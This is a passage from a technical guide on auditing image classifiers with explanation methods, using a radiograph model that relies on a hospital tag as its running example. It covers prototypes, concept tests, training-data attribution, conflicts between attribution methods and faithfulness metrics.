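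These corner patterns are much like a hospital tag, except that Baniecki and Biecek trained the networks to keep the explanations unchanged, which ordinary training does not do. When the concealment failed, the network sometimes highlighted the pattern. The hospital's training images also contain the tag, so an auditor who looks through the prototypes of a network trained on them is more likely to find it.

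Prototypes that represent shortcuts also arise without any attacker. Le and colleagues list text markers on radiographs, image edges and coloured artefacts on skin as examples, and describe three remedies:

- **Cropping** the image to the relevant region would remove a tag in the corner, but not one that overlaps the hand, and not blur.
- **Spatial constraints** use outlines drawn by experts to penalise prototypes in the wrong places during training. They are less useful if a cell over the wrist already contains information about the tag.
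- **Pruning** sets the weight of a shortcut prototype to zero, as researchers have done with PIP-Net. Someone has to recognise the shortcut first.

Few developers check whether their prototype explanations are right. Of the 101 studies that Le and colleagues examined closely, 26 offered explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Le and colleagues chose 49 of the 101 partly because those studies introduced new methods, so the figures may not be typical of routine applications. Still, an auditor who receives prototype explanations from a supplier should assume that nobody has tested them until the supplier shows otherwise.

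### A sensible prototype from a model that reads the tag

The radiograph model could rely on the tag and still produce sensible prototypes, as an invented example shows. Suppose one layer has two activations, the first for how mature the bones look and the second for the tag. The typical pre-puberty example is a tagged young hand at (1, 4), and the typical late-puberty example is an untagged older hand at (3, 0). The model classifies each radiograph by whichever of these two examples is closer.

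| New radiograph | Activations | Distance to pre-puberty example | Distance to late-puberty example | Closer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young child, with tag | (1, 4) | 0 | 4.5 | Pre-puberty |
| Teenager, no tag | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0 | Late puberty |
| Young child, no tag | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | Late puberty |
| Teenager, with tag | (3, 4) | 2 | 4 | Pre-puberty |

The hospital's data contain only tagged young children and untagged teenagers. For both, the model returns the hand a radiologist would have chosen from an atlas, so a review of a thousand such cases would find nothing wrong. The error appears only when the tag, or its absence, suggests a different age than the bones do.

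The auditor can create those missing cases by pasting the tag onto radiographs of teenagers and erasing it from radiographs of young children. If the closest example changes when only the tag changes, the layer represents the tag strongly enough to affect similarity. A real network may not predict the age group of the closest example, so the auditor should also record whether the prediction changes.

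## Linking the methods so that one result guides the next

Pasting the tag onto teenagers' radiographs would quickly expose the fault in the hospital's model, but only an auditor who already suspects the tag would do it. Linking the methods helps here because one method's result can provide a case for the next to explain, a concept to test or a region to edit.

### A working order

For an image classifier, the following order makes sense:

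1. Survey typical and unusual cases. This comes first because it requires no suspicion. The auditor looks at typical radiographs for each age group, at radiographs that resemble none of them, and at the model's errors.
2. Write down suspicions. Typical pre-puberty images with letters in the corner suggest one, and a difference in sharpness between hospitals suggests another. Writing them down before testing makes it harder to adjust them to the results later.
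3. Test each suspicion as a concept. This takes only a few dozen example images. If the model's activations do not separate tagged from untagged radiographs at any layer, the tag can move down the list.
4. Locate the concept in individual images. A high score for "hospital tag" may come from a direction that mixes the tag with young bones, and a map can show whether the response comes from the corner or the wrist.
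5. Trace the behaviour to training data. This is expensive and needs the supplier's cooperation, and a ranked list of radiographs is easier to interpret once the auditor knows what to look for.
6. Intervene. The auditor changes the tag in the images, the activations or the training data, and measures whether the output changes as the earlier steps predict.

The last four steps test only what the auditor already suspects, so they can miss the tag if nobody noticed it in the first two, even when they are done well. The auditor should therefore return to the survey whenever the model makes errors that those suspicions don't explain.

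### Finding unusual cases with SimplEx

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced SimplEx, which explains a new case as a mixture of known ones. The auditor chooses a set of reference examples, called the corpus, which need not come from the training data. SimplEx then finds the weighted average of their activations that comes closest to the activations *h* of the new case:

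$$\hat h = \sum_c w_c\,h_c \quad \Big(w_c \ge 0,\ \sum_c w_c = 1\Big) \qquad\qquad r = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert$$

The weights show which examples the case resembles, and the residual *r* measures how much of the case the corpus cannot account for. SimplEx works on the last layer before the output, where the model's score is a linear function of the activations, so the same mixture also approximates the score.

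In the invented layer from the previous section, suppose the corpus consists of a tagged young hand at (1, 4) and an untagged older hand at (3, 0). A radiograph identical to either has a residual of 0. For a tagged teenager at (3, 4), the best mixture is 80% of the young hand and 20% of the older one, with a residual of 1.8. An untagged young child at (1, 0) gets the opposite weights and the same residual. Sorting radiographs from highest to lowest residual would put these two at the top, which are the cases where the tag and the bones conflict. But if the model had stopped representing bones altogether, the tagged teenager would have the same activations as the tagged young hand and a residual of 0.

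Crabbé and colleagues tried this on a model trained on American patients to predict death from prostate cancer. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, and sorted all 200 by residual against an American corpus. This picked out the British patients more reliably than nearest-neighbour methods did.

The choice of corpus can change the conclusion. One British patient whom the model misclassified looked similar to several correctly classified patients when the corpus was American, but when it was British, the most relevant example was a patient the model had also misclassified. An auditor should therefore build the corpus from the hospital's own patients, with known outcomes, rather than accept one from the developer.

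SimplEx also links examples to features. It applies a version of Integrated Gradients to the activations instead of the output to score each part of each corpus example by its contribution to the mixture. For the radiograph model, this could highlight the corner of the tagged radiograph of a young hand.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

The OSCAR procedure described earlier combines heat maps across a whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends the procedure to keep the images separate. The new version still compares the audited model with an attribute model and a model trained on balanced data, but it computes two maps for each image. One shows the regions that support the audited model's agreement with the attribute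 model, and the other shows the regions that support its agreement with the balanced model. The method then sorts images with similar pairs of maps into groups, usually eight. Each group has a prototype, an average pair of maps shown beside the images that fit it best.

Achara and colleagues tested this on faces, chest radiographs, birds, lymph-node tissue and skin lesions, after skewing the training data. On the chest radiographs, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower areas outside the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. Of the ten most typical images in one group of faces, the model misjudged the hair colour in nine, and nine showed men. They also used the groups' error rates on half of the test images to rank the other half by risk of error. The top fifth contained much more than a fifth of the errors, so the ranking is a good guide to which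 images to inspect first.

The evidence that the models used the highlighted regions is mixed. For one chest network, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of label and sex from 41 points to 30. On tissue images, where the attribute was the medical centre, covering them widened the gap by 4 to 10 points. Achara and colleagues suggest that those shortcuts may be staining and scanner characteristics that spread across the whole image. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions worked better. With the group maps, this narrowed the average gap for all ten combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1 to 12.8 points.

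The method still requires a known attribute, such as the hospital. If an auditor doesn't have one, the paper recommends first using slice discovery, which searches for subsets of the data where a model does badly.

### Linking concepts to places and data

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, draws a separate heat map for each concept. It builds on a method that passes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit *j* divides its share *R*ⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

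$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the total. The one change in concept relevance propagation is that, at a chosen layer, the score passes back through only the units for one concept. Suppose the radiograph model's "pre-puberty" score passes 6 points to a unit for the tag and 4 to a unit for the wrist. An ordinary heat map adds the two, while this method draws one map for the 6 points and another for the 4. To learn what a unit represents, the auditor looks at the images in which the unit contributed most to an output.

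Achtibat and colleagues traced a watermark in this way. A network had correctly labelled a photograph of a safe, and the heat map highlighted a band containing a watermark. The most relevant units in that band responded to white strokes in written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant units one after another showed that they supported the answer but did not decide it. Using a reverse search, the researchers then found that one of these units also helped the network to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs had similar watermarks. The same unit helped with a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions.

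Achtibat and colleagues also asked people without specialist training to judge from explanations whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they were right 89% of the time when the border had influenced the prediction and 73% of the time when it had not. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, yet these participants reported the highest confidence. All participants knew to look for the border, so the study shows only that the method helps people check a suspicion they already have.

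*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes a model's units searchable by text. For each unit, SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate it most, runs them through a second model that matches pictures with words, and averages the results into one vector. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the units whose vectors are closest to that word's vector, along with the images that activate them and the classes they affect.

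Units that match nothing on the auditor's list are worth inspecting too. Dreyer and colleagues inspected such units in a network that recognises oxen and found some for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which tended to occur with oxen in the data. Inspecting these units partly fills a gap left by TCAV, which tests only for concepts that someone has named beforehand.

They then generated pictures that contained a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart, but no ox. When a picture contained only one of these, its ox score was easy to tell from those of real ox photographs (an AUC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Units for background or spurious features were also relevant in all 26 other classes they examined. The auditor therefore needs to measure how much such features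 change the output, because few image classifiers would pass an audit that failed every model with such a unit.

For hand radiographs, the result would depend heavily on the second model. A general-purpose model would probably recognise letters in a corner of the image but not the maturity of a wrist bone, so the auditor would need one trained on medical images.

### Training-feature attribution

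A list of influential training radiographs does not show which features made them influential. Training-feature attribution highlights those features in each radiograph by computing the radiograph's influence score and then applying feature attribution to that score instead of to the model's output.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on film reviews in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which gives away whether the review is positive. Replacing the rating with its opposite (a 9 with a 1, for example) flipped 34% of the classifier's predictions, so the classifier clearly used the ratings. In 100 reviews with ratings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often each method put a rating among its top five tokens.

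| Method | Rating in the top five |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution: gradients | 64% |
| Feature attribution: Integrated Gradients | 78% |
| Influence alone | 0% |
| Influence + gradients | 98% |
| Influence + Integrated Gradients | 78% |
| Influence + word classifier | 48% |
| Similarity + gradients | 84% |
| Similarity + Integrated Gradients | 53% |
| Similarity + word classifier | 99% |

The last six rows are hybrids, three of which choose training reviews by influence and three by similarity to the new review. The word classifier learns which words separate the highest-ranked training reviews from the lowest-ranked ones. Influence alone can't rank words, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in a review equal weight, and common words probably ranked above the ratings. Influence alone may therefore have chosen the right reviews despite its score of 0%.

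Their second test used a shortcut that feature attribution cannot isolate. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, and it tends to answer yes when they share words. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting any of those words reveals nothing about the overlap. The training pairs also contain words that don't overlap, so a highlight on a shared word is informative there. Two hybrids based on similarity ranked a shared word highest in 72% and 81% of cases, compared with 38% and 40% for two based on influence and 17% for a random choice.

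No hybrid was best at both tasks. Influence with gradients found 98% of the ratings but did poorly on shared words, while similarity with Integrated Gradients did worse than plain feature attribution on the ratings. Since an auditor can't know in advance which kind of shortcut is present, running at least one hybrid of each type would be sensible.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words in film reviews that predicted the label during training but not in testing. Nine graduate students then tried to identify the planted words from explanations of misclassified reviews. They identified 3.7% with influential reviews alone, 31.6% with feature attribution and 47.0% with a hybrid of the two. The students mostly gave up early when given only influential reviews. With nine people, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be chance, but the result for influential reviews alone is poor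 enough to take seriously.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be the need for a good validation set, which has to include cases where the artefact affects the model's answer. For the radiograph model, these could be tagged hands, or untagged ones that the model gets wrong because the tag is missing.

### When the shortcut is missing from the image

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) extended the method to images and tested it on a case of the second kind. They put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such sheep, an ordinary heat map highlighted the animal and could not have highlighted the square, which was not in the photograph. The most influential training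 images were sheep with the square, and training-feature attribution highlighted the square in them.

Their influence score compares the direction in which a training image *z* pushes the parameters with the direction for the new image *x*. The heat map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels of *z*:

$$S(z,x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\,\nabla_\theta L(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{map} = \nabla_z\,S(z,x)$$

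To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained a small network on the result for one more step. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the new image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the highest-scoring pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept random ones. This supports using the maps to interpret one further training step, but is weaker evidence about what the network learned over its whole training run.

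The same problem as with the sheep arises when the hospital's model classifies a young child's untagged radiograph as late puberty. Feature attribution could reveal the missing tag only if the baseline were a tagged copy of the radiograph, and training-feature attribution can suggest that baseline.

### From a concept to the examples that taught it

Tracing a single output to training data can return examples that only share its wording or appearance. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept's direction in the activations and looks for the training data that affect it. Its simplest approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster, but they became less accurate when the data differed substantially. An auditor could start from the direction for "hospital tag" instead of one teenager's radiograph, as long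 as the direction doesn't also represent young bones.

Researchers investigating the Russian replies from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, discussed earlier, used descriptions of the model's activations to decide what to search for in the training data. Anthropic's system card for the model describes this in a case study on unexpected language switching.

Such a description is a lead to check against the data. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder trained from deliberately implausible initial guesses rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

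Training examples that plausibly explain a behaviour may not have caused it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* studied behaviours that appeared after fine-tuning in OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. For each behaviour, the researchers removed the training documents with the highest attribution scores and retrained the model. This did not remove the behaviours, perhaps because many other documents taught the same thing. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* also uses activations to match changes in behaviour to training examples, and includes the necessary check of editing the dataset and retraining.

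### When to change the order

If the auditor can easily test a suspicion by editing the input, they should do so immediately. Erasing a tag is quick, and if the answers don't change on a good range of radiographs, concept scores and training-data analysis for the tag are probably not worth the effort. If the answers do change, those methods can help establish where the fault came from and whether the model relies on related cues, such as another hospital's tag.

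When the model makes an unexplained error, the auditor has reason to start with that case. The auditor can make a heat map first and move on to the training data if the map highlights only what a radiologist would expect. For a suspected cue with no fixed location, such as blur, it is better to skip the map and edit the whole image.

Auditing a credit model usually takes fewer steps. Its inputs are named columns, such as income and debt, so the auditor can often go directly from feature attribution to an intervention. Concept tests are still useful if the auditor suspects that several columns together stand in for something the lender left out.

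An auditor who can only query the model has to rely on the survey, query-based feature attribution and edited inputs. An auditor who finds a fault this way can report it without knowing which training data caused it, and can ask the supplier to find out before the model goes back into use.

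## Why explanations of the same model conflict

An auditor who runs several methods on one model will usually get some results that seem to contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. The study covers only feature attribution, so it doesn't measure how often, say, a heat map conflicts with a concept test.

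The data scientists saw a conflict when two methods had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19), put the top features in a different order (18), or differed on which of two particular features mattered more (16). One of them had seen bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind that the methods gave different numbers. All but one thought the numbers weren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total.

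### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. As an invented example, suppose two methods explain why a model gave a loan applicant a high risk of default. Ordered by size, their scores are:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy, +0.4 | Bankruptcy, −0.5 |
| 2 | Income, −0.3 | Age, −0.3 |
| 3 | Debt, +0.2 | Income, −0.2 |
| 4 | Age, −0.1 | Debt, +0.1 |

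The first four measures look only at each method's top *k* features. The last two use any set of features the user cares about, here all four. With *k* = 3, the results are:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that both methods name | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 0.33 |
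| Signed rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.40 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

A supplier who reported only feature agreement could make these two explanations look fairly close, although they differ on whether the bankruptcy raised or lowered the risk.

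### From tables to pixels

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). For a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on loan applications, which had 20 features, and it was worse for a classifier of news sentences, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

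On photographs, agreement depended heavily on which methods were compared. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain much of this contrast. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide regions and fit a linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients, unlike SmoothGrad, multiplies its gradients by the distance from a baseline.

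A correlation over all pixels can also overstate the differences between two maps that matter to an auditor. The hospital tag covers a small part of a radiograph, so two maps could both be brightest on the tag and still have a correlation near zero because they rank the thousands of background pixels differently. An auditor would learn more by adding up each map's scores over the tag, the wrist and the other bone regions, and comparing the totals.

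### How people choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from companies) five pairs of explanations of the defendant model, chosen because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases, they answered "it depends".

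Participants' reasons for favoring one explanation over another had little to do with the model: 33% cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two used a measure such as faithfulness.

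Intuition may be the most dangerous of these reasons in an audit. If one heat map highlights the wrist and another highlights the corner with the tag, a radiologist will naturally find the first more convincing, but discarding the second would remove the evidence of the fault.

### Four causes of conflict

It helps to separate four causes, because each calls for a different response.

**The methods measure different things.** A plain gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel, while KernelSHAP estimates how much a feature contributed compared with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it would be strange if the two agreed. The auditor doesn't need to resolve the difference and can report both results, stating what each one measures.

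**The methods address the same question but use different specifications.** The Shapley values of (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) for the same two-feature model were an example. This can also happen within a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images. They then replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how the network's output changed elsewhere. When they varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them, the resulting maps sometimes contradicted each other.

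Explanations of the same model conflict partly because replacing a patch of an image also adds new content. Patches are often filled with the darkest pixel value, but dark areas in radar images usually mean water, so the filled patch looks like a small lake. When Schlegel and Hänsch replaced regions with random noise, the network consistently mistook the noisy patches for water too. Similarly, an auditor who fills the corner of a hand radiograph with a patch from another image could add another tag.

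**At least one result contains estimation error.** LIME, KernelSHAP and TCAV all rely on random samples, so their results vary between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that TCAV scores for the same model and concept change with the random images used as negatives. The variance of each image's derivative is inversely proportional to the number of random images, but the TCAV score may remain unstable even when that number is large. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes this to the way the score counts the signs of the derivatives, which flip at zero. If 40 of 100 pre-puberty radiographs have derivatives very close to zero, small changes in the concept direction could move the score by as much as 0.4. Averaging over several directions, each built from separate images, reduces this variation.

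**One method fails on this model.** A plain gradient, for instance, can miss an important feature where the output has levelled off. Concept tests can instead flag a concept that the model doesn't use. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested TCAV with concepts that seemed unrelated to the image class, such as a texture for great white sharks, and got a false positive in every layer. An auditor of the radiograph model could include a control concept such as "zebra stripes". If that concept also tests positive for pre-puberty, the positive result for "hospital tag" is very weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

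### A protocol for attribution methods

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two attribution methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare how they treat absent features and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave no difference that could explain it.

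Suppose Integrated Gradients highlights the wrist in a tagged radiograph, while KernelSHAP highlights the tag. In step 1, the auditor may find that KernelSHAP explains the probability of "pre-puberty" and Integrated Gradients explains the score from which the model computes that probability. In step 2, the auditor may find that Integrated Gradients uses the average pre-puberty training image as its baseline. That image contains the tag, so the tag in the new radiograph appears to contribute almost nothing. Step 3 is easy for Integrated Gradients because its scores should add up to the difference in output between the radiograph and the baseline. If they add up to 3.1 and the difference is 4.0, the calculation needs more integration steps.

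In this example, the baseline is the most likely cause. The auditor can test that by rerunning both methods with the same untagged baseline and the same output.

A disagreement that remains after all four steps doesn't show that either method is wrong. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can share an output, features and a baseline and still divide the credit differently, as with min(*x*₁, *x*₂). Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey set a stricter condition, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also share a path and a perturbation distribution. The auditor should therefore add the rule for dividing credit to step 2. Any disagreement that still remains could come from a method that fails on this model or from a software bug.

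### Finding regions where methods agree

Two methods may disagree over a whole dataset but agree within parts of it. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, present a procedure that looks for such parts. They trace disagreement between comparable attribution methods to interactions between features and to features that depend on each other, and illustrate both with the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

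where *x*₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One method measures the effect of *x*₁ alone, averaging over everything else. It gives *x*₁ a score of zero, because its effects of 3*x*₁ and −3*x*₁ cancel out. Another method removes *x*₁ while keeping the other features, and gives it 3*x*₁*x*₂. If the auditor splits the data by *x*₂, both methods give 3*x*₁ in one half and −3*x*₁ in the other.

In the example, *x*₄ also tends to be higher when *x*₃ is higher. A conditional method therefore attributes some of *x*₃'s effect to *x*₄, while a marginal method does not. Splitting the data by *x*₃ removes that difference.

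GRANITE finds splits the way a decision tree does. It tries cutting the data at various values of each feature, keeps the cut that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this within each part. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Across three kinds of model and four pairs of methods, one level of splitting left 21–42% of the original disagreement on average, and three levels left 2–16%. One split separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single global effect for the hour of the day would describe neither pattern well.

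The procedure works best when effects change abruptly. If they change gradually, it may need so many regions that the result is hard to read. Herbinger and colleagues tested it only on tabular data, so it is more immediately useful for a credit model than for a radiograph model.

Agreement within a region can also be misleading. Suppose an auditor lists each radiograph's features in a table, including whether it has a tag, and GRANITE splits the data on that column. The tag doesn't vary within either half, so every method that uses only that half as its reference gives the tag a score of zero. The methods then agree about the tag, but this is no evidence that the model ignores it. The split is a better clue, but it could mean either that the tag interacts with other features or merely that it tends to appear with young bones, so the auditor would still have to test the tag directly.

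### Conflicts between families

The four causes also apply to conflicts between families, but the six measures do not, because a heat map, a concept score and a list of training images don't rank the same things. For each conflict, the auditor has to work out which states of the model could have produced both results, then choose a check that can tell those states apart. Four conflicts could easily arise with the radiograph model.

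#### The map marks the tag, but the concept test is negative

The concept test may have missed the tag because its example images had tags in a different corner. Nicolson and colleagues found that concept directions can depend on location. The auditor may also have tested only one layer. Or the test may have used radiographs that already had the tag, so a small step towards "more tag" made no difference. Alternatively, the map may be misleading, for instance because the corner contains a bright film edge as well as the tag.

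The auditor should first check whether the linear classifier could separate tagged from untagged images. If it did little better than guessing, the negative result doesn't indicate whether the model uses the tag. If it did separate them, the auditor should repeat the concept test at several layers, with tags in the usual corner, on untagged radiographs of older children. If the result is still negative, erasing the tag while leaving the film edge in place can show whether the map was right about the tag.

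#### The concept test is positive, but the map shows nothing

Here the concept direction may represent young bones as well as the tag. *ICON decomposition* (2026) also describes this problem with correlated concepts. If the auditor used the hospital's own tagged images as examples, the direction could also represent the contrast or blur that its X-ray machine produces, and these have no single location for a map to highlight. The map may be wrong if its baseline contains the tag. Or the two explanations may not conflict, because the concept score describes the whole class, while the map describes one radiograph, which may not have a tag.

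Next, the auditor rebuilds the concept direction from pairs of radiographs that differ only in the tag, and tests a control concept alongside it. If "hospital tag" still scores high and the control doesn't, the auditor can make a new map for a tagged radiograph of a teenager, with the untagged original as the baseline.

#### Tagged training images are influential, but the tag is not used on this input

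Suppose the most influential training images all have the tag, but erasing the tag from the new radiograph doesn't change the model's answer. The simplest explanation is that the model learned about young bones from those images, since every pre-puberty training image has the tag. Or the model may have learned both cues, and the bones in this radiograph are enough without the tag. The influence scores may instead reflect an earlier stage of training, since TracIn includes contributions that later steps may have undone.

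The auditor should look at the score as well as the answer. If erasing the tag lowers the log-odds of "pre-puberty" from 6 to 2, the tag supplied most of the evidence, but the probability falls only from 99.8% to 88% and the answer stays the same. If the log-odds hardly change, the auditor should next try a tagged teenager, whose bones do not support "pre-puberty". If the tag has no effect there either, the model probably learned something other than the tag from the influential images.

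#### The prototype looks sound, but the map does not

The model returns a typical pre-pubertal hand as the closest example, while the heat map highlights the tag. Both images may contain the tag, which a viewer comparing hands could easily overlook. Or the auditor may have chosen the prototype at a layer where similarity depends mostly on bones, while the output depends more on the tag. If the prototype comes from a converted model, the two explanations may describe different networks. The heat map could also be wrong, for example because a black baseline makes it easier for bright letters to receive a high score than for dark pixels.

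Once the auditor has confirmed that both results come from the deployed model, erasing the tag from the new radiograph gives four possible outcomes:

| | The prediction changes | The prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The closest example changes** | The tag affects both similarity and the output | The tag affects similarity, but other features may be enough for this output |
| **The closest example stays the same** | The map was right about the tag, and the closest example misses what decided the output | The bones may be enough here, or the map may be wrong |

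For either outcome in the right-hand column, the auditor should repeat the test on a radiograph of a teenager with a tag added.

### Whether disagreement helps the auditor

Some researchers consider disagreement between explanations useful. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that displays the results of three attribution methods alongside decision rules extracted from the same model. Users look for places where these conflict and compare them with what they know about the field. Three specialists who tried the interface found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to link the rules to the attribution scores.

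Domain knowledge can help someone notice odd behaviour, but it can't establish which explanation is faithful. A radiologist knows that a tag should not affect an estimate of bone age, but doesn't know whether it affects this model's estimate. If users resolve conflicts by keeping the explanation that makes the most medical sense, they repeat the mistake of the participants who relied on intuition.

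In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) worry more about what happens after users notice a disagreement. They trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes, then compared the heat maps from before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They compared two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both build a map from a late layer's activations and gradients but weight them differently. The table gives the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means that both highlighted exactly the same area.

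| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations when they are generated with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when they are generated with Grad-CAM++. A supplier could therefore choose whichever method makes its network look better. Elangovan and Ting accept that the methods measure different things, but they ask which result should decide whether a hospital uses the network. They argue that having several methods "produces ambiguity rather than insight" unless there is a way to resolve such conflicts.

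They want researchers who make claims about stability to report at least two methods, and developers to name their attribution method when they apply for regulatory approval. Both would make it harder to select a flattering result. Their advice to prefer networks such as DenseNet201, whose stability scores vary little between methods, is less convincing, because a network that always relies on a tag could have very stable maps under every method. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault of the explanation, because fine-tuning changes the network and a faithful map should change with it.

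Elangovan and Ting are right that practitioners lack guidance, but using a single method would hide the conflict. In the radiograph audit, the disagreement over the corner of the image is valuable because it gives the auditor a reason to erase the tag and see whether the model's output changes. If the auditor can't run such a check, the report should describe the conflict as unresolved, even if one explanation looks more plausible.

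## Tests that can settle which explanation is right

Researchers often compare conflicting explanations by scoring each one for faithfulness. They change the input, record how the model's output changes, and check whether the change matches what the explanation implies. Three such measures are common. In each, *s(x)* is the model's score for the output being explained.

- Infidelity applies to attribution scores φ. It measures how badly they predict the effect of changing the input by various amounts *I*. Lower is better.
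- Sufficiency keeps only the set of features *R* that the explanation names. Lower is better, because a small drop means those features are enough to support the output.
- Comprehensiveness deletes the named features and keeps the rest. Higher is better, because a large drop means the output depended on them.

$$\text{INF} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big] \qquad \text{SUF} = s(x)-s(x_R) \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

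Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a radiograph has three parts, and the model gives these invented probabilities of "pre-puberty" when the auditor leaves in only some of them:

| Parts left in | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tag, wrist and fingers | 0.9 |
| Wrist and fingers | 0.8 |
| Tag and fingers | 0.7 |
| Tag and wrist | 0.7 |
| Tag only | 0.7 |
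| Wrist only | 0.1 |

One explanation attributes the prediction to the tag and another to the wrist. The tag has better sufficiency, at 0.2 against 0.8 (lower is better). The wrist has better comprehensiveness, at 0.2 against 0.1 (higher is better), because the bones can almost replace the tag when it is missing. Infidelity doesn't resolve the conflict. If the auditor deletes one part at a time, an attribution of 0.1 to the tag and 0.2 each to the wrist and fingers has a perfect infidelity of zero, yet it ranks the tag last.

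Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a single model and input for which each of the three measures gives its best score to a different explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that such measures also conflict in practice on tabular data. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that the scores also depend on how missing features are treated, so these measures share a problem with the attribution methods.

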